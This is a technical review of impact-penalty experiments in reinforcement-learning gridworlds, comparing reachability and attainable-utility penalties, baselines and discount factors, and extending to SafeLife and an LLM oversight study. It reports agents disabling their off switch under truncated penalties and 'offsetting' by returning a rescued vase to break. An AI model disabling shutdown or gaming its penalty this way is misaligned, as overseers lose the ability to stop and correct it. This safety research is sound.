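Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents with tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward for each action in each state and updates it from experience. Training lasted 10,000 episodes. The agents began by exploring at random, explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and did not explore in the last 1,000.

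The study covered three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) and three measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility). The reachability discount factor was 0.99 or 1, and the difference was truncated or absolute. Excluding the combinations that make no sense or did not work leaves 24 penalties, each run with 20 random seeds.

A performance measure hidden from the agents tracked how well each one did what the designer actually wanted, with a score of 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unsafe one. For each penalty in each environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on this measure.

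Turner and colleagues used five environments with episodes of at most 20 steps. Each had a side effect the agent should avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Completing the task earned a reward of 1, and causing the side effect incurred a hidden penalty of 2. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. The defaults were a discount factor of 0.996, a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary rewards.

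| Penalty | Baseline | Difference | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Absolute | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Truncated | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Absolute | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Absolute | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
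| Relative reachability | Inaction | Truncated | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The top two rows differ only in the form of the difference, and their outcomes differ only for the off switch. The relative reachability agent's results are harder to interpret because it differed from the agent in the top row in its baseline, form of the difference and auxiliary rewards, and had a lower penalty weight of 0.2.

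Turner and colleagues infer from the other rows that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and the absolute difference. That seems likely, but neither group tested this agent in an environment with an off switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in their other three environments, where it did well.

Two of those environments gave the same result for every discount factor and form. In the sushi restaurant, the starting-state baseline led agents with relative reachability or attainable utility to take the dish off the belt, and the other baselines didn't. In the box environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes it irreversibly into a corner. Any push makes the starting state unreachable, so the unreachability measure gave the maximum penalty for both routes and the agent took the shortest one. Relative reachability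 and attainable utility led to near-optimal behaviour. Every state in such a small grid is nearby, so a discount factor of 0.99 barely changes how much the agent loses by putting the box in the corner.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

In Krakovna and colleagues' version, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, an episode lasts 20 steps, and moving does not reduce the reward. They call it offsetting when the agent collects this reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, so the task alone gives no reason to offset.

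With the starting-state and stepwise baselines, every penalty led to the desired behaviour. With the inaction baseline, the results varied:

| Penalty, with the inaction baseline | $\gamma_r = 1$ | $\gamma_r = 0.99$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreachability | leaves the vase safe | puts it back |
| Relative reachability, truncated | leaves the vase safe | puts it back |
| Relative reachability, absolute | puts it back | puts it back |
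| Attainable utility, truncated | not tested | mixed |
| Attainable utility, absolute | not tested | puts it back |

An agent that has rescued the vase can still put it back and let it break, so it can reach every state that is reachable from the baseline. Truncated relative reachability without discounting therefore gives a penalty of zero, and the agent has nothing to gain from putting the vase back.

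The agent would not be penalized for smashing the rescued vase, either. Once the vase has broken in the baseline, only states with a broken vase are reachable, and an agent that smashes the rescued vase can still reach all of them. The penalty would therefore be zero whether or not the agent smashes it. This penalty passes the test because it adds no bad incentive to a task that had none, but it does not protect the vase.

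With discounting, the time it would take to break the vase counts as a loss. Suppose the agent would need five extra steps to put the vase back and wait for it to break. Each state with a broken vase then has only $0.99^5$, or about 95%, of the reachability it has from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for the missing 5% at every step. It has already collected its reward of 50 and loses no reward by moving, so even a tiny penalty makes it worth putting the vase back.

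Neither lowering $\beta$ nor moving $\gamma_r$ closer to 1 removes this incentive. At $\gamma_r = 0.9999$ the shortfall is only 0.05%, but an agent that optimizes perfectly would still act on it. Although $R_\gamma$ converges to $R_1$, the agent's best behaviour changes only when $\gamma_r$ is exactly 1.

The absolute difference causes offsetting even without discounting, because it penalizes the gain in reachability from rescuing the vase. Once the vase has broken in the baseline, no state with an intact vase is reachable from the baseline state. An agent that keeps the vase safe can reach many such states, and it incurs a penalty for them at every step until it breaks the vase. With a very large $\beta$, the penalty for rescuing the vase outweighs the reward. With a smaller one, the agent rescues the vase and then breaks it, and no value in between gives the desired behaviour.

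By the same reasoning, truncated attainable utility with discounting should also lead to offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues were surprised that it did so only some of the time. They thought this was probably because the values had not converged.

The other two baselines avoid the problem for different reasons. With the starting-state baseline, breaking the vase would add to the penalty because the vase is intact in the starting state. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized only once for taking the vase off the belt, when it receives the reward of 50. Putting the vase back would then incur a new penalty through the rollouts, so the penalty protects the rescued vase.

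Turner and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Both of their agents that used the inaction baseline put the vase back, including the one that used truncated relative reachability with a discount factor of 0.996. That agent planned with a perfect model, so poor exploration is unlikely to explain its behavior.

They explain both failures by saying that states with an intact vase have different values in the baseline. This explanation fits attainable utility with the absolute difference. But truncated relative reachability ignores those states because they are gains, so its penalty must come from the broken-vase states being farther away. They also mention the earlier finding that relative reachability passes when reachability is undiscounted.

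Neither group tried a threshold, but one can work out its effect here. With a cutoff of 0.5 and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state counts as reachable if it is at most 68 steps away. If the grid is small enough that every reachable state is within that distance, the thresholded penalty equals the undiscounted one, and its truncated form also gives the agent no reason to put the vase back.

### The off switch

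The off-switch environment follows an earlier example by Turner and colleagues. The agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Two steps are too few to reach the goal, so the best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and let the episode end with the task unfinished.

With the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent disabled the switch under the truncated forms of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the absolute forms. Discounting made no difference for relative reachability. Turner and colleagues also found that, with the stepwise baseline, changing to the truncated form was enough to make the agent disable the switch. Both results match the earlier argument for penalizing gains.

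The unreachability measure also led the agent to leave the switch alone, presumably because the penalty depends only on whether the agent can reach the baseline state. Here the baseline is the state after shutdown, which an agent without a working switch can't reach, so it gets the maximum penalty. In relative reachability, the loss of that state is only one term in an average over all states.

The result also depends on how the environment represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that it does not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

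The two studies got different results with the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with this baseline. They think this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch with the same baseline. Their explanation is that the agent can still disable the switch at the start, so its attainable utilities are already those of an agent that will stay on, and disabling the switch barely changes them.

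The penalty weights may account for some of the disagreement. Turner and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.67 and report that this agent left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. At those weights, the penalty of $\lambda$ for ending the episode exceeds the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal or disable the switch.

Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ by hidden performance, and in this environment an agent that gives up on its task gets the best possible score. Their search may therefore have picked a weight that made the agent passive. This is a guess, because neither group ran the other's settings.

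### How the discount factor affected performance

Turner and colleagues also varied the discount factor for a version of their agent that learned without a model. Low values led to the large penalties for movement mentioned earlier. A value of about 0.996 worked best in the crate environment, and performance fell as the discount factor approached 1.

A result from a later paper shows why low values act as a penalty on movement. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), consider two states that the agent can travel between with certainty, in at most $k$ steps either way. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, they prove that the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

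$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

Attainable utility is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the difference is at most a fraction $1-\gamma^k$ of that maximum. For neighbouring squares, where $k=1$, this bound is half of the maximum at $\gamma = 0.5$ but 0.4% at $\gamma = 0.996$. A single step can therefore look like a large change in what the agent can do when the discount factor is low.

Turner and colleagues wrote that performance fell at discount factors near 1 because the agent needed more samples to learn the auxiliary values. By the earlier contraction argument, even with a known model, an initial error takes about 1,150 rounds of updates to fall to 1% of its original size at a discount factor of 0.996, and four times as many at 0.999. An agent in these experiments had 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, and it acted at random in the first 4,000.

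Turner and colleagues used one $\gamma$ for both the auxiliary values and the agent's own task, so this sweep doesn't isolate the effect of the discount factor inside the penalty. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a goal ten steps away is worth only about 0.001 to the agent at the start, so the agent would have little reason to move even without a penalty. The best value, 0.996, is a compromise between several effects in one small environment with a fixed amount of training, so it is weak evidence about which discount factor best represents eventual reachability.

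Krakovna and colleagues kept the two discount factors separate but tested only 0.99 and 1. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because of convergence problems. These could arise if the agent can stay in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, since the undiscounted total $1+1+1+\dots$ is infinite and each update raises the estimate further. Reachability avoids this because it counts only the first arrival. The long-run average reward would also stay finite, but neither study tried using it instead of the total.

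### What the gridworlds could not test

None of these experiments tested whether discounting makes the penalty for distant losses negligible, because losses within 20 steps are not distant. A state 20 steps away still has a reachability of 0.82 at $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and 0.92 at 0.996. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli describe gridworlds of this kind as having dozens of states. Even in a grid with 100 states, no shortest path is longer than 99 steps, and a state that far away has a reachability of 0.37 at $\gamma_r = 0.99$. The inversion distance, beyond which losing a state forever is penalized less than a one-step delay, is 458 steps at the same discount factor.

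The offsetting result shows a different fault of discounting. The agent put the vase back because it was penalized for a delay of a few steps, not because distant losses had too little weight. An undiscounted penalty would do better in this test whether or not distant losses are a serious problem in practice.

Krakovna and colleagues' agents also learned reachability with a method that assumes a deterministic environment. At first, an agent treats every state as unreachable from every other. When it sees a transition, it links every state that could lead to that transition to every state that could follow it, and records the shortest path. A transition therefore counts as fully reliable after one success. For the door that jams forever after half of all first pushes, a single successful push would give an estimate of 0.99 with discounting and 1 without, although the true values are 0.495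 and 0.5. The experiments therefore don't test how the penalties handle uncertain access.

The same assumption explains why Krakovna and colleagues have no off-switch results for the stepwise baseline. The method for computing inaction rollouts required a deterministic environment, and they say that the off-switch environment was not deterministic.

They chose $\beta$ using the hidden performance measure, which already reflects which side effects the designer minds. A penalty is meant to replace that information, and a designer who had it could use the measure as the reward. A pass means that at least one of eight weights produced the desired behaviour, and a fail means that none did, so the failures are stronger evidence. Turner and colleagues' results have less of this problem, since their attainable utility agents kept one weight across all five environments.

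### Larger environments

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. SafeLife has billions of states and random events, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green cells that its reward ignores. With one auxiliary reward, the penalty reduced side effects in all four tasks, to between 28% and about 75% of their level under the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

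The episodes were long enough for distance to matter, averaging 780 steps on one task with the penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* lists a discount factor of 0.97 in its appendix. With that discount factor, a reward 200 steps away retains 0.2% of its value, and the inversion distance for a reachability penalty would be only 115 steps. The method still worked, perhaps because the agent mostly destroys patterns right next to it, and nearby losses are barely discounted at any reasonable discount factor.

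But the experiment can't settle either question, because the penalty always used the absolute difference and the tests of different settings didn't vary the discount factor. They varied the penalty weight, the auxiliary rewards and the number of training environments. The results for the penalty weight do fit the earlier calculations. As the final weight rose from 0.1 to 5, the average reward fell from 30.9 to 0, and the agent eventually stopped moving. With discounting, the absolute difference penalizes nearly every step, so a large enough weight makes standing still the best option.

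The future-task method from Krakovna and colleagues' later paper is a test of the truncated form, although its formula looks different. The agent receives a reward for each possible goal state, and the size of the reward depends on whichever is slower to reach it, the agent or an imaginary agent that has done nothing so far. If they need $n$ and $n'$ steps, the reward is

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \gamma^{n'} - \max(\gamma^{n'}-\gamma^{n},\,0).$$

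The agent cannot influence the first term on the right, and the second is the truncated difference. This explains the equivalence with relative reachability in deterministic environments. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such penalties, also notes this equivalence. The equivalent version of relative reachability is discounted and truncated and uses the inaction baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the exact version and the neural-network approximation. They chose the largest $\beta$ at which the agent still completed its task or, in the approximate version, earned at least 90% of the reward. Unlike the 2019 procedure, this method does not require a hidden performance measure. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

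| Environment | No penalty | Exact, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Neural network, $\gamma = 0.95$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase on the shortest path | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box that can end up in a corner | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The discounted, truncated form prevented every side effect in the environments where it could be computed exactly. The neural network did worse, but it also used a lower discount factor, so it's unclear how much of the decline is due to the discounting.

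These experiments left out the rescue from the conveyor belt, on which the same combination of discounting, truncation and baseline had failed in 2019. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the agent would have a reason to put the vase back. They don't want to rule out all offsetting, because some of it is desirable, such as closing the front door after leaving for the shop. They suggest rewarding the agent for every step on which the rescued vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt. The agent then loses its reward if it breaks the vase. This works as long as the reward per step is larger than the penalty per step.

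Setting the discount factor to 1 would handle both examples without changing the reward. With truncated, undiscounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for keeping the rescued vase. Opening the door also incurs no penalty if the agent can return home from the shop, but letting the vase break inside adds a penalty at every later step, so the agent has a reason to close the door. However, an agent with this penalty fails the off-switch test.

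### Absolute differences without reachability

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the absolute difference but replaces attainable utilities with arbitrary scores. In its main experiments, weaker language models act as overseers and score the actions that a stronger model proposes. The penalty is the sum of $\lvert q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\rvert$ over the overseers, where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action. The penalty weight rises after a harmful choice and falls otherwise. On programming tasks, the agent made a harmful choice 9.7% of the time, against a target of 10%.

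Higher safety scores are better, but the absolute difference penalizes an increase in score as much as an equal decrease. Suppose ten overseers each give the baseline action a safety score of 0.6. An action that they all score at 0.9 receives a penalty of 3, the same as one that they all score at 0.3. The truncated difference would give the first action a penalty of 0 and the second a penalty of 3. Overman and Bayati varied the number of overseers and the choice of baseline action but did not test the truncated form.

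The absolute difference does help with their proof that a large enough weight always makes the agent fall back on the baseline action, which they assume is harmless. The proof requires every other action to have a positive penalty, but under the truncated difference, an action that no overseer scores below the baseline would have a penalty of zero. A result in their appendix requires only that every *harmful* action have a penalty above some fixed minimum. The truncated form could therefore keep the guarantee if every harmful action lowered the scores by at least some minimum total.

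Discounting plays no part in these scores, but it is used in an appendix experiment where an agent crosses a 10-by-12 gridworld while trying not to harm the animals there. Overman and Bayati compared a fixed penalty weight with their adjustable one. At nearly equal rates of harm, the total reward was 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. Both agents used the absolute difference and a discount factor of 0.99, so the improvement came from the weight alone. The goal is 20 moves from the start, so again no state was far enough away for discounting to make its loss negligible.
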